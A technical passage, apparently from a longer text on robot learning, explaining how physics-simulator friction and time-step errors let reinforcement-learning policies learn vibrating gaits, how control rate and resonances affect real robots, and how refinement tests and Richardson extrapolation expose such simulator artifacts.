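1. In the loaded step, the previous load is zero, so the limit is zero. The push accelerates the foot to 0.08 m/s and moves it 0.4 mm.
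2. In the unloaded step, the previous load is 40 N, so the limit is 20 N. Friction stops the foot with a force of 16 N, although the ground carries no load.

The foot advances 0.4 mm every 10 ms, or 4 cm/s, without lifting. The energy balance looks normal because the motor supplies 3.2 mJ in the loaded step and friction removes it in the unloaded one. But comparing friction with $\mu f_n$ at every step exposes the error, because the unloaded step has 16 N of friction when the limit is zero.

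This example exaggerates the delay. In one PGS variant that Beker and colleagues describe, the solver updates each contact's normal force before its friction, so a single foot would get the right friction limit. On a robot with several feet, though, the normal force at one foot depends on the forces at the others, which start from the previous step's values. If the solver makes only a few passes, some of the delay may remain.

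### Why policies learn to switch

A policy may switch rapidly even when friction is exact. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain this with a result from the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose that the action $a$ lies between −1 and 1 and affects the motion in proportion to its size. At each instant, the best action maximizes

$$b\,a - c(a),$$

where $b$ is the rate at which the action improves future reward, and $c$ is the cost of the action. The solution depends on the cost:

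| Cost of action | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | −1 or 1, depending on the sign of $b$ |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ | −1, 0 or 1 |
| $a^2$ | $b/2$, cut off at −1 and 1 |

Control theorists call the first solution bang-bang control. A reward for speed alone, with no penalty for effort, therefore favors full force in either direction. When $b$ stays at zero for a while, the formula doesn't determine the action, and the ideal bang-bang solution may have to switch infinitely often. A policy can switch at most once per control period, so it approximates that solution by vibrating at the control rate. For example, a policy restricted to −1 and 1 can average a force of 0.2 by choosing 1 in 60% of its decisions and −1 in the rest.

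To see how common this is, Seyde and colleagues took four learning algorithms that normally draw actions from a normal distribution and made them choose between the two extremes instead. The restricted policies scored about as well as the unrestricted ones on most of the simulated tasks. The unrestricted policies also chose extreme actions much of the time, particularly on the Walker and Quadruped tasks. On a cart-pole task that penalized effort, the unrestricted policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up but rarely used them while balancing it.

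Random exploration adds to the shaking. Most policies draw each action from a normal distribution and clip it to the limits. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation equals the limit, 32% of the actions land exactly on a limit. Each draw is also independent of the last, so the noise changes abruptly at every decision. Szulc, Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2020), in *A framework for reinforcement learning with autocorrelated actions*, warn that this noise shakes a real robot, wastes energy and can damage the hardware.

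Later work has tried to keep the advantages of extreme actions without the vibration. Growing Q-Networks, a method published in 2024 by members of Seyde's group, starts training with coarse action choices and gradually adds finer ones.

### Reports of vibrating and sliding feet

In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a Unitree B1, a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that uses PhysX. They then ran the same policy in MuJoCo, with a 5 ms physics step and a control loop that repeated every 2 ms, and on the physical robot.

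In Isaac Gym, the robot's turning rate oscillated persistently at high frequency when the arm was low. When the robot should have been still, its turning rate was typically off by 0.30 radians per second, compared with 0.05 with the arm higher. The reward included terms for energy efficiency and a regular gait, but these evidently did not prevent the oscillation. In MuJoCo, the robot moved more smoothly under the same policy, but its feet slid while it stood still.

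Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the sliding by raising one MuJoCo setting, the ratio of friction stiffness to normal-contact stiffness, from 1 to 100. They consider the resulting grip unrealistically strong, which is debatable because under Coulomb's law a standing foot should not slide at all while the sideways force on it is below the friction limit. Le Lidec and colleagues, by contrast, fault softened friction, which in their tests made a standing quadruped's feet oscillate sideways instead of coming to rest.

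The sliding was not an exploit, because the policy had trained only in Isaac Gym and could not have learned to use a weakness in MuJoCo. It is less clear whether the oscillation was one. It did not persist on the physical robot with the arm low, which suggests that the simulator caused it, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to PhysX's abrupt contact impulses. But switching simulators changes many things at once. The physical robot's body also shook when the arm was high, so some of the vibration may come from the policy.

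In *ACERAC*, Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2021) trained simulated walkers in PyBullet, a version of Bullet for robot learning, at the usual time discretization and at ones three and ten times finer. At the finest discretization, some policies earned extraordinarily high rewards in three of the four tasks. They suggest that these tasks need fast reactions, but a policy that had learned to exploit contact at the faster rate could also earn such rewards.

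The soft robots that vibrated across the floor are a clearer example of an exploit, but the evidence is an anecdote. Many reports also omit the settings needed to repeat a test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and their simulators, found that none of the papers introducing the engines it compared gives a default physics step, and that the number of solver iterations is stated for only four engines.

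### Machines that really move by vibrating

A bristle robot is a brush head with a small unbalanced motor on top. As the motor vibrates, the slanted bristles bend under load and push the robot forward, then spring back and slide when the load drops. Kilobots, swarm robots about 3 cm wide, use two vibration motors to move at about 1 cm/s on three stiff legs. Some microscope stages work similarly. A piezoelectric element moves the stage slowly while the stage sticks to it, then pulls back so fast that the stage slips.

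The foot in the earlier example becomes such a machine if the leg pulls backward with 16 N in the unloaded step instead of not pushing. Under exact Coulomb friction, the foot then slides backward 0.2 mm while unloaded and another 0.09 mm before friction stops it once it is loaded. It grips the ground while the leg pushes forward. The result is genuine motion at 2.9 cm/s, although the force from the leg averages zero.

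The simulator with the delayed friction limit moves this foot at 4 cm/s in the wrong direction. Vibration can therefore be a workable way to travel even when the simulated result is wrong, so rejecting every vibrating gait would also discard designs that would work.

### Changing one setting at a time

Before looking for an exploit, an engineer can check whether the gait depends on the vibration by replacing each pair of successive actions with their average and rerunning the simulation. If the robot walks as before, the policy was switching between actions to approximate an intermediate force, and the vibration only wastes energy. If the robot stops walking, either the vibration drives the gait or the policy relied on it for balance, and the next three tests matter.

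Increasing the number of **solver iterations** while keeping both clocks fixed tests only for errors caused by stopping the solver before it converges. In the example, once there are enough iterations for the friction limit to reflect the current load, the false drift stops, and the foot that also pulls backward reverses to the correct direction. More iterations won't remove the friction pyramid's bias or the creep of regularized friction. Turning the robot 45 degrees relative to the friction axes can reveal the pyramid's bias.

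**Physics step.** We can shorten $h$ while keeping the control period at 5 ms, so that the leg applies the same forces at the same times. The speeds below come from applying the friction rule step by step. They are in cm/s, and positive numbers mean forward motion.

| Leg force and friction limit | $h$ = 5 ms | $h$ = 2.5 ms | $h$ = 1 ms | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push only, previous load | +4.0 | +1.75 | +0.4 | 0 |
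| Push and pull, current load | −4.0 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Push and pull, previous load | +4.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.9 |

As the time step shrinks, the false drift fades toward zero, while the genuine motion settles at 2.9 cm/s. A large change after the first halving does not by itself prove an exploit, since the last row changes sign before reaching the correct answer. Sensitivity to the step size also depends on the contact model. Le Lidec and colleagues found that a dragged cube, which really was sliding, was much more sensitive to the step size under the relaxed cone than under the exact law.

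Another test is to change the control period $T$ while keeping the physics step $h$ fixed. A policy trained at one rate may fail at another even if the physics is accurate, so it is better to retrain it at the new rate or replay a simple pattern of forces. If a retrained gait vibrates at the new control rate, the controller's clock sets the frequency, whereas a bristle robot's frequency depends mostly on its motor and bristles. But harmless bang-bang switching also follows the clock, so this test can't identify an exploit on its own. In the example, doubling $T$ to 10 ms with a 5 ms physics step only slows the false drift from 4 to 3.5 cm/s, while the genuine motion under the exact law doubles to 5.8 cm/s.

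Recording the force at each foot during these tests is also useful, but the force at a single foot may not match what a real sensor would measure. Le Lidec and colleagues found that solvers that treat contacts one by one can add sideways forces that pull the feet against each other. These forces cancel out, so the robot's motion stays correct.

### What the remedies change

Only a more accurate friction calculation removes the reward for exploiting friction errors. The common remedies act on the policy instead, and their effect depends on why the gait vibrates.

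An effort penalty works well against switching that doesn't increase reward. Under a quadratic penalty, a policy that alternates between −1 and 1 to average 0.2 is penalized 1 per decision, while a steady action of 0.2 is penalized 0.04 for the same average force. Even a small penalty makes the steady action better. If the vibration increases reward, however, the penalty has to exceed that increase.

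An action-rate penalty has the same limit. It subtracts $w(a_k - a_{k-1})^2$ from the reward for each change of action, so full switching loses $4w$ per decision, and a policy will still vibrate if doing so gains more than that. Seyde and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on the Walker and Quadruped tasks. The actions became smaller and smoother, but the gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise, and the Quadruped earned less of the original reward. When rewards were rare, effort penalties could also prevent learning, because the policy kept its actions small and never found the reward.

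CAPS, which Siddharth Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalizes a policy for acting differently in successive states or in nearly identical ones. On a real quadrotor drone it cut power consumption by almost 80%, which suggests that the original policy's vibration had been reaching the motors. Lipschitz-constrained policies, introduced for humanoid robots in 2024, are trained with a penalty on their sensitivity to inputs, and they have controlled real humanoids while walking.

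Limiting how sensitive a policy's actions are to its inputs makes it hard for the policy to reverse its action after a tiny change in the robot's motion. The limit is much less effective if the policy also receives its own previous action as an input, as Liu and colleagues' policy does. For example, the rule $a_k = -a_{k-1}$ reverses the action at every step, yet its output changes no more than its input. CAPS would still discourage this rule because it penalizes differences between successive actions.

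Autocorrelated exploration makes each random disturbance resemble the last. In Łyskawa and Wawrzyński's method, a correlation of 0.5 between successive noise values halves the average squared jump between them, compared with independent noise. Their algorithm was best or tied for best in 8 of 12 combinations of task and time discretization. Autocorrelated noise protects hardware during training and can improve learning, but it doesn't change the reward, so the learned policy can still vibrate once the noise is switched off.

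A low-pass filter blends each new action with the filtered one before it:

$$\bar{a}_k = \beta\,\bar{a}_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,a_k.$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the filter shrinks a command that switches between −1 and 1 at every decision to a ninth of its size, and it delays slow commands by about four decisions, or 80 ms at 50 decisions per second. If the filter runs during training, the policy can't use large, fast reversals, though it may still exploit smaller or slower ones. Adding the filter only after training hides the vibration, and a gait that depended on it may stop working.

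## Choosing a control rate that the real machine can follow

A gait can pass every test in a simulator and still shake the real robot. Most robot models have rigid links and ideal hinges, but real links bend, gears have play and sensor mounts vibrate. Smaller physics steps won't reveal these motions, because the model doesn't include them. A policy's control period partly determines whether it excites them.

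### What the motors receive

Suppose that a policy makes 50 decisions per second and alternates between full force forward and full force backward. The zero-order hold keeps each force constant for 20 ms. Two decisions make one cycle, so the motor receives a 25 Hz square wave. If full force is 1, this wave is a sum of sine waves:

$$u(t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left[\sin(2\pi f t) + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin(6\pi f t) + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin(10\pi f t) + \dots\right], \qquad f = 25\ \text{Hz}.$$

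The motor therefore also pushes at 75 Hz with an amplitude of 0.42 and at 125 Hz with an amplitude of 0.25, although the policy makes only 50 decisions per second.

Suppose a camera mount resonates at 75 Hz with a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 2%. At resonance, a vibrating force moves the mount $1/(2\zeta) = 25$ times as far as a steady force of the same size. The 75 Hz component of the alternating force alone makes the mount swing about 10.6 times as far as steady full force would bend it, so a mount that bends 0.1 mm under steady full force vibrates by about 1 mm in each direction. In a rigid model, the camera doesn't move relative to the robot's body. The alternating force can also damage the gears, because their teeth may cross the gap between them and hit each other at every reversal.

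Smooth commands contain high frequencies too. If a policy's decisions trace a 5 Hz sine wave, the hold turns that wave into a staircase. The staircase contains components at 5 Hz and at 5 Hz above and below every multiple of the control rate. Each component at frequency $f$ has a relative amplitude of

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f T)}{\pi f T}\right|.$$

That gives 98% at 5 Hz, 11% at 45 Hz and 9% at 55 Hz. If a part resonates at 45 Hz with 2% damping, the 45 Hz component would make it vibrate with an amplitude 2.7 times the deflection caused by a steady force equal to the sine wave's amplitude. A plot with one point per decision would show only the 5 Hz wave.

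### Fast vibrations that look slow

Sampling a sensor 50 times per second can only capture motions slower than 25 Hz. A faster vibration appears as a slower one, which is called aliasing. For a vibration at 45 Hz, the reading at sample $k$ is

$$\cos\left(2\pi \cdot 45 \cdot \tfrac{k}{50}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi k - 2\pi \cdot 5 \cdot \tfrac{k}{50}\right) = \cos\left(2\pi \cdot 5 \cdot \tfrac{k}{50}\right).$$

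These readings are identical to those of a body swaying at 5 Hz. A policy that has learned to counter swaying will push at 5 Hz against a motion that isn't there, and the push can start a real sway. The held correction also contains the 45 Hz component calculated above, which acts on the vibrating part and either damps or amplifies the vibration, depending on its timing. Neither case occurs when a policy is trained on a rigid model.

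An anti-aliasing filter removes the vibration before the policy samples the sensor. Filtering the 50 Hz readings afterward doesn't work, because by then the vibration looks like an ordinary 5 Hz motion. The filter adds delay, though. A standard second-order low-pass filter that cuts the 45 Hz vibration to a tenth of its amplitude delays slow motions by about 16 ms. Reading the sensor at 1,000 Hz and averaging the 20 readings in each control period cuts the vibration to 11% and adds about 10 ms of delay. The hold adds another 10 ms on average. For a 5 Hz motion, the combined 20 ms delay is a lag of 36 degrees, enough to destabilize a controller with little margin. The simulator used for training should therefore include the same filter.

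Some vibrations don't appear in the samples at all. If a part vibrates at exactly 50 Hz, every reading falls at the same point in its cycle, so the reading never changes. The policy can't damp this vibration either, because a force held constant for one full cycle of an undamped part leaves the part with the same position and velocity it had at the start. The force changes the motion only between samples.

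A simulation log with one entry per control period has the same gaps. Logging every physics step helps, but with a 5 ms step the log still captures only frequencies below 100 Hz.

### The Rohrs example

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains while it runs. By 1980, researchers had proved several such controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which determines how strongly the machine delays and weakens fast inputs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed what can happen when that assumption fails.

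In their example, the designer's model of the machine and the desired response to a command $r$ are

$$\dot{y} = -y + 2u, \qquad \dot{y}_m = -3y_m + 3r.$$

The controller applies $u = k_r r + k_y y$ and adjusts both gains according to the error $e = y - y_m$:

$$\dot{k}_r = -re, \qquad \dot{k}_y = -ye.$$

The simulated machine delays $u$ through a fast, heavily damped response, with transfer function $229/(s^2 + 30s + 229)$, which the designer's model leaves out. With this lag, the loop becomes unstable once $k_y$ falls below about −17, whereas in the designer's model negative feedback is stable at any strength.

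Rohrs and colleagues found two ways the system could become unstable, one of which was a command at a particular frequency. At 16.1 radians per second (2.6 Hz), the lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees, so corrections reinforce the error. The command $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ made the system unstable, while a slightly larger command at 8 radians per second did not.

The other route needs only a constant sensor error. Suppose the command is zero, the sensor reads 3 units too high, and $y$ is the measured output. The error $e$ then equals $y$, so $\dot{k}_y = -y^2$ and the gain can only decrease. Feedback reduces the reading to $3/(1 - 2k_y)$ but never to zero. Integrating from the starting gain of −0.65 gives $k_y = -17$ after about 800 seconds. In the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the output likewise seemed to settle for a long time before it became unstable. With a tenth of the sensor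 error, the same drift would take a hundred times as long, so a short test could easily miss the problem.

The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited this conclusion to algorithms implemented as published and suggested a stable backup controller. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recommended monitoring whether the command contains enough information to adjust the gains. If it doesn't, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting, to avoid fitting a model to bad data.

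Another remedy is to limit the gain directly. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) applies this to the same machine, with $k_r$ fixed and $k_y$ kept between −16.7 and 16.7. The paper proves that all signals then stay bounded, and removing the limit made the simulated system unstable. But bounded signals can still include large tracking errors. Under one constant command, the gain cycled in and out of the region near its limit indefinitely. Choosing 16.7 also requires knowing that instability begins near 17, which depends on dynamics that the model omits.

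More general guarantees have a similar weakness. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), one early general solution guaranteed only negligible robustness, because its bounds grew very fast with uncertainty about the machine. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when the unmodeled part stays below a threshold. It adds that a larger neural-network model may shrink that part but can also lower the threshold.

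A trained policy with fixed weights can't drift like this once it is running, but training on a rigid model can have a similar result. If the model stays stable at every gain and stronger feedback keeps improving the score, nothing in training keeps the gain within the range that the real machine can tolerate.

### How the control period affects learning

A higher control rate reduces aliasing. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński give typical rates of 200 to 500 Hz for real robots and 20 to 60 Hz for the simulated benchmarks on which researchers develop learning algorithms. But raising the rate can stop a policy from learning.

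Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved this for Q-learning. This family of methods estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ for one control period and then following the policy. Let $V(s)$ be the future reward from following the policy throughout, $r$ the reward per second, $\gamma$ the discount per second, and $F$ the rate at which the state changes. For small $T$,

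$$Q(s,a) \approx r(s,a)\,T + \gamma^{T}\,V\big(s + F(s,a)\,T\big) = V(s) + O(T).$$

The differences between actions shrink in proportion to $T$, while $V(s)$ does not. If one action is worse than another by 1 unit of reward per second, their Q-values differ by 0.02 with a 20 ms period and by 0.001 with a 1 ms period. A network whose estimates are off by 0.005 can rank the two actions at 20 ms but not reliably at 1 ms.

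Random exploration can also disappear when control periods are very short. If a policy picks a random action in a tenth of its decisions, these actions average out before they move the robot. Tallec and colleagues proved that the motion becomes deterministic in the limit as the period shrinks.

Their remedy is to learn $(Q - V)/T$, which keeps its size as the period shrinks. They compared this method with DDPG, a standard algorithm based on Q-values, on five simulated tasks. With shorter periods, DDPG performed worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah, which are walking and running tasks, and its performance varied more on Pendulum. The new method was fairly robust on Pendulum, Ant and Bipedal Walker. It was not clearly robust on Half-Cheetah, and noise obscured the results on Cartpole.

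Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, studied PPO and SAC, two widely used algorithms that Tallec and colleagues had not tested. They simulated an arm reaching for a target and varied the control period from 4 to 64 ms. They kept the physics step at 2 ms because changing it would also have changed how the arm responded to the same actions.

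With standard settings, PPO failed to learn when it made a decision every 4 ms. Each update used 2,000 decisions, which cover 32 seconds at 16 ms but only 8 seconds at 4 ms. The failure was prevented by using more decisions per update, so that each update covered the same amount of time, and adjusting the smaller batches within it to match. On a physical robot arm, standard PPO settings that worked at 40 ms also performed much worse at 10 ms, and raising the number of decisions per update from 400 to 1,600 restored the performance.

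The discount factor is harder to adjust. Scaling it with the control period should keep the policy's time horizon constant, but for PPO this made learning worse at short periods, so Farrahi and Mahmood scaled it only for longer ones. For SAC with a 16 ms period, the best discount per decision was 0.851 on the reaching task and 0.9987 on a double pendulum. These values correspond to horizons of roughly 0.1 and 12 seconds, so an engineer has to tune the discount at least once for each task.

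These results make it harder to interpret the test of retraining a vibrating gait at another control rate. If the gait disappears at a shorter control period, it may have relied on numerical error, or the algorithm may have failed to learn. To tell which, the engineer needs to rescale the learning settings along with the control period.

### Checking a policy against the machine's resonances

Unmodeled dynamics may be why Liu and colleagues' physical quadruped shook with its arm raised, although the simulated one stood nearly still in Isaac Gym. A flexible arm or delay in the motors could explain the difference, as could errors in the contact model. Distinguishing between them requires measurements from the machine:

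1. **List the resonances.** Tap each link and sensor mount and record its acceleration at 1,000 Hz or more, or sweep a small motor command through a range of frequencies. Repeat this in several poses and with the heaviest load, because extra mass lowers the frequencies.
2. **Find their aliases.** For each possible control rate, subtract the nearest multiple of that rate from the resonance and ignore the sign.
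3. **Bound the policy's frequency content.** Take the commands from a simulated run, repeat each held value once per millisecond, and compute the spectrum of the resulting staircase. At each resonance, multiply the amplitude by $1/(2\zeta)$. If the camera mount may vibrate no farther than steady full force would bend it, the command's amplitude at 75 Hz must stay below 4% of full force. Smoothness penalties and filters can reduce it.
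4. **Extend the model.** Add the most troublesome resonances as masses on damped springs, and include the measured delay of the sensors, filters and motors.
5. **Test the same policy again.** Vary each frequency and damping ratio over the measured range, and try one or two control periods of extra delay.

For four example resonances, the second step gives the following apparent frequencies:

| Resonance | Sampled at 50 Hz | Sampled at 100 Hz | Sampled at 200 Hz |
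|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Hz | 18 Hz | 18 Hz | 18 Hz |
| 45 Hz | 5 Hz | 45 Hz | 45 Hz |
| 75 Hz | 25 Hz | 25 Hz | 75 Hz |
| 110 Hz | 10 Hz | 10 Hz | 90 Hz |

Sampling at 100 Hz keeps the 45 Hz vibration from appearing as a slower one. But a policy running at 100 Hz can also reverse its force at every step, producing a 50 Hz square wave that applies much more force near 45 Hz than a smooth command at the lower rate does. A higher control rate therefore works best with a limit on how fast the commands can change.

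If the policy fails the repeated test, the engineer can retrain it on the extended model or change the control rate. Even if it passes, the first trials on the physical robot should use low motor power and a fast accelerometer, because the list of resonances may be incomplete.

The extended model also needs a suitable integrator and physics step. With semi-implicit Euler, a 75 Hz resonance is unstable at any step above 4.2 ms, so the common 5 ms step is too long. Implicit Euler remains stable, but even at 1 ms it adds a damping ratio of more than 0.2. That is over ten times the mount's real damping, enough to hide the vibration that the test is meant to detect.

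## Testing a result by shrinking the time step

A refinement test is broader than energy balances, eigenvalues and friction checks, which each detect one kind of error. It repeats a simulation with smaller physics steps to check whether the behavior survives, since numerical error from time stepping should fade as the step shrinks. *Physical AI* recommends the test as a safeguard that takes little compute. It advises replaying a sample of accepted trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discarding any behavior that no longer succeeds. The test is best done before generating a large dataset, because an unnoticed artifact ends up in thousands of training examples.

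### The audit in order

1. Freeze the policy. Stop training, fix the network's weights and use the policy's mean action instead of random draws. Save a set of starting states and use it for every run.
2. Hold the control period $T$ fixed. If $T$ is 16 ms, a physics step of 8 ms gives two steps per decision and a step of 4 ms gives four. Convert anything else that the program counts in physics steps, such as a motor delay of three steps or a random push with a fixed chance per step.
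3. Halve the physics step $h$ at least three times.
4. At each step size, tighten the contact solver's tolerance and raise its iteration limit until the result stops changing. The previous step's forces, from which many solvers start, are closer to the answer when steps are short, so an unfinished solve can look like an error of the integrator.
5. Compare the outcomes, such as speed or success rate, along with the created energy and the deepest overlap.
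6. Only then vary the control period, using the smallest physics step. This changes what the policy can do, so a different result here is no evidence of numerical error.

"Replaying" can mean running the policy again or feeding the recorded commands back to the simulator. Recorded commands keep the inputs identical, which suits a short event such as a single jump. But a walking robot will soon fall over under recorded commands, because nothing corrects the small differences between the two runs. Running the policy again is better for anything longer than a few contacts.

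### Extrapolating to a step of zero

Take an invented example. A simulated robot has learned to run with a control period of 16 ms and a physics step of 8 ms, and three halvings give the following speeds:

| Physics step | Speed (m/s) | Change (m/s) | Extrapolated limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 4.00 | | |
| 4 ms | 3.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 ms | 2.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 ms | 2.25 | −0.25 | 2.00 |

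Each change is half the previous one. If this continues, the remaining changes will lower the speed by another 0.25 m/s, to 2.00 m/s. That would mean half of the original 4 m/s was numerical error, and that 2.25 m/s is still 12.5% too fast even though the last halving changed the speed by only 10%.

The last column uses Richardson extrapolation. It assumes that for small steps the outcome is

$$v(h) \approx v_0 + C h^p,$$

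where $v_0$ is the value for an infinitely small step, $p$ is the order and $C$ is a constant. Two runs are enough to eliminate $C$:

$$v_0 \approx v(h/2) + \frac{v(h/2) - v(h)}{2^p - 1}.$$

With $p = 1$, the runs at 2 ms and 1 ms give $2.25 - 0.25 = 2.00$.

The order comes from three runs:

$$p \approx \log_2 \frac{v(h) - v(h/2)}{v(h/2) - v(h/4)}.$$

In the example, the changes shrink by a factor of two, so $p$ is 1. If they had shrunk by a factor of four, $p$ would be 2 and the speeds would have been 4.00, 2.50, 2.13 and 2.03 m/s. Extrapolating from the first two of these speeds with $p = 1$ would give a limit of 1.00 m/s, half the correct value. The fourth run is used to check that the order stays the same.

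Simulations with impacts usually show first-order error, even if the integrator has higher-order accuracy on smooth motion. *The semi-explicit nonsmooth Newmark time integrator for robust unilateral contact* (2026) compared three contact methods with an exact solution. The error of every method was proportional to the time step, both when the object kept all its speed after a bounce and when it kept 80%. The paper attributes this to the impacts, which all three methods resolve only to first order.

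The observed order can also be higher than the proven one. Anderson and Revzen (2024) built an integrator for robots that make or break many contacts almost at once. They proved that it is first-order accurate whenever the proof's assumptions hold, and they measured second-order accuracy on the models they ran. Other models may not reach second order, so an auditor should use the order measured on the behavior in question.

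Small errors in the outcomes can make the estimated order unreliable. If the speed at 2 ms were off by 2%, the observed order from the last three runs could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.5. An order that changes a lot from one halving to the next means either that the outcomes are too noisy or that the steps are still too long for the formula. The steps were too long in the spring wall example, where the energy gain rose at the first halving.

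Some outcomes don't approach their limit smoothly as the time step shrinks. The ball flying at a thin wall got through from 87.5% of starting phases with a 10 ms step, 75% with 5 ms, 50% with 2.5 ms and none with 1.25 ms. The change doubles with each halving instead of shrinking, and extrapolating from the first two values to a zero time step would predict that 62.5% of the balls pass through the wall. For tunneling, the condition on speed and thickness is a better guide than the trend across step sizes.

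### Chaotic contact

When a robot drops a handful of cutlery, a tiny difference in one collision changes the next, and soon every piece is in a different place. If each collision multiplies a small difference by ten, a difference of one micrometer grows to a meter in six collisions. Halving the time step may halve the initial difference, but that delays the divergence by only about a third of a collision. Two runs with different steps will therefore end differently even if both are accurate enough for any practical purpose.

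The distribution of outcomes over many runs can still converge. If the speed varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the average over 200 runs has a standard error of about 0.035 m/s. First-order extrapolation from two such averages more than doubles the uncertainty, to about 0.08 m/s. That is precise enough to distinguish 2 m/s from 4 m/s, but not to confirm a gain of a few percent.

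Averages can hide an exploit that works only occasionally. If a false contact adds 1 m/s in one run out of twenty, it raises the average by 0.05 m/s, which would be barely detectable in 200 runs. It would be easier to see in the fastest runs. An event that never occurs in 200 runs could still have a true frequency of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Some contact-rich behaviors are not chaotic. A policy that keeps correcting its balance can pull slightly different runs back together, so single trajectories remain comparable for much longer.

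### Contact settings that depend on the step

The test assumes that only the accuracy changes with $h$, but in many simulators the model changes too. One example is the rule that removes a fixed fraction of an overlap per step. With a fraction of 0.2 and a 5 ms step, a contact clears 20% of the overlap every 5 ms. With a 2.5 ms step, the same fraction clears 36% in that time, so the contact is stiffer. To keep the original behavior, the fraction has to fall to about 0.106.

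The contact method behind CENIC, the integrator by Kurtz and Castro, makes joint limits and rigid connections stiffer in proportion to $1/h^2$, so halving the time step $h$ makes them four times as stiff. This is deliberate, because the intended joint limit is perfectly rigid and a smaller step brings the simulation closer to it. For a rubber foot with a measured stiffness, the same rule would make the simulation match the real robot less closely as the step shrinks.

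An easy way to check whether the contact model changes with the time step $h$ is to let a body rest on the ground and measure how deep it sinks at each step size. A 1 kg body on a spring of 10,000 N/m should sink about 1 mm at any step size. If the depth changes with $h$, the contact model is changing too. This can be fixed by specifying the contact parameters in physical units, as a stiffness and a damping coefficient, and keeping them the same at every step size. If the simulator doesn't allow this, a changed outcome could be due to either time-step error or the change in the contact model.

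### Errors that survive refinement

A result can also converge neatly to the wrong value. The clearest case is gliding, the hovering of sliding objects in MuJoCo and Drake. Castro, Han and Masterjohn (2023), in *Irrotational Contact Fields*, give the height of the gap for SAP, one of Drake's contact solvers:

$$\phi = \mu\,(h + \tau_d)\,\|v_t\|.$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $v_t$ is the sliding velocity and $\tau_d$ is a time that grows with the contact's damping. Without damping, the expression reduces to the earlier $h\mu v$, which vanishes as $h$ goes to zero.

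With damping, part of the gap remains as the time step shrinks. Suppose a foot slides at 0.2 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and $\tau_d$ of 20 ms. Steps of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ms give gaps of 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 mm. The observed order is exactly 1 and the extrapolated limit is 2 mm, so the result passes the refinement test, even though the gap is zero under Coulomb's law. Castro and colleagues show that MuJoCo's model has the same inconsistency and point out that users have to choose between realistic damping and a small gap.

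Their own alternative, the Lagged model, eliminates gliding. It computes the friction limit from the normal force at the start of the step. This kind of delay let a foot slide forward in the earlier example of alternating loads. Castro and colleagues found the delay noticeable only in violent impacts, where the normal force changes quickly, but a policy that switches the load on a foot at every decision also changes that force quickly. Even so, the Lagged model is better to audit because its error fades as the step shrinks, so a refinement test can expose it.

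Other errors don't come from the integrator and stay the same at any step size. Collision detection supplies the contact points and the directions in which surfaces push. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating this information from local geometry, none of which was correct in every test case. They add that no contact solver can correct the resulting errors, which are worst near the sharp edges of meshes. A smaller step only runs the same faulty routine more often. The false collisions that threw a can out of a basket were errors of this kind, since PhysX reproduced them from the recorded poses alone.

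To catch such errors, the auditor has to compare the simulation with the law it is meant to obey. A sliding object should touch the surface, friction should stay within its limit, and bodies that are clearly apart should not push on each other.

### When a frozen policy fails

If the robot falls over as soon as the step shrinks, the policy may have depended on numerical error to succeed, or it may only have adjusted to that error. A coarse step can add damping to the joints or detect each landing a few milliseconds late. A policy trained under those conditions will push a little too hard or too early in a more accurate simulation, even though the robot might still be capable of the task.

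Retraining at the fine step separates the two cases. In the invented example, the frozen policy slowed to about 2 m/s. If several new policies trained with a 1 ms step reach 3.8 m/s, the robot can run nearly as fast as it did at the coarse step, and the old policy was just badly tuned. If they all stay close to 2 m/s, the higher speed probably required numerical error. Several random seeds are necessary because a single training run can fail by chance. The control period stays the same, so the learning settings don't need rescaling as they do in tests of the control rate.

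Retraining at the fine step helps show whether the robot can do the task, but it doesn't show that the original policy works. That policy has to work on a real machine, which has no time step, so its failure at the fine step is reason enough not to deploy it.

The computing time is usually manageable. Rudin and colleagues trained their walking policy in under 20 minutes with a 5 ms step. Halving the step three times would multiply the number of physics steps by eight, so training would take less than 2 hours 40 minutes, even if physics accounted for all of the original time.

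### Letting the integrator choose the step

CENIC carries out a small refinement test, called step doubling, at every step. It computes the next state twice from the current one, once with a single step of length $h$ and once with two steps of length $h/2$, and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error.

When nothing is in contact, CENIC's basic step is semi-implicit Euler, so the earlier mass on a spring can serve as an example. Its exact position after 10 ms is 99.50 mm. One 10 ms step gives 99.00 mm, and two 5 ms steps give 99.25 mm. These two simulated results differ by 0.25 mm, which is also the error in the second.

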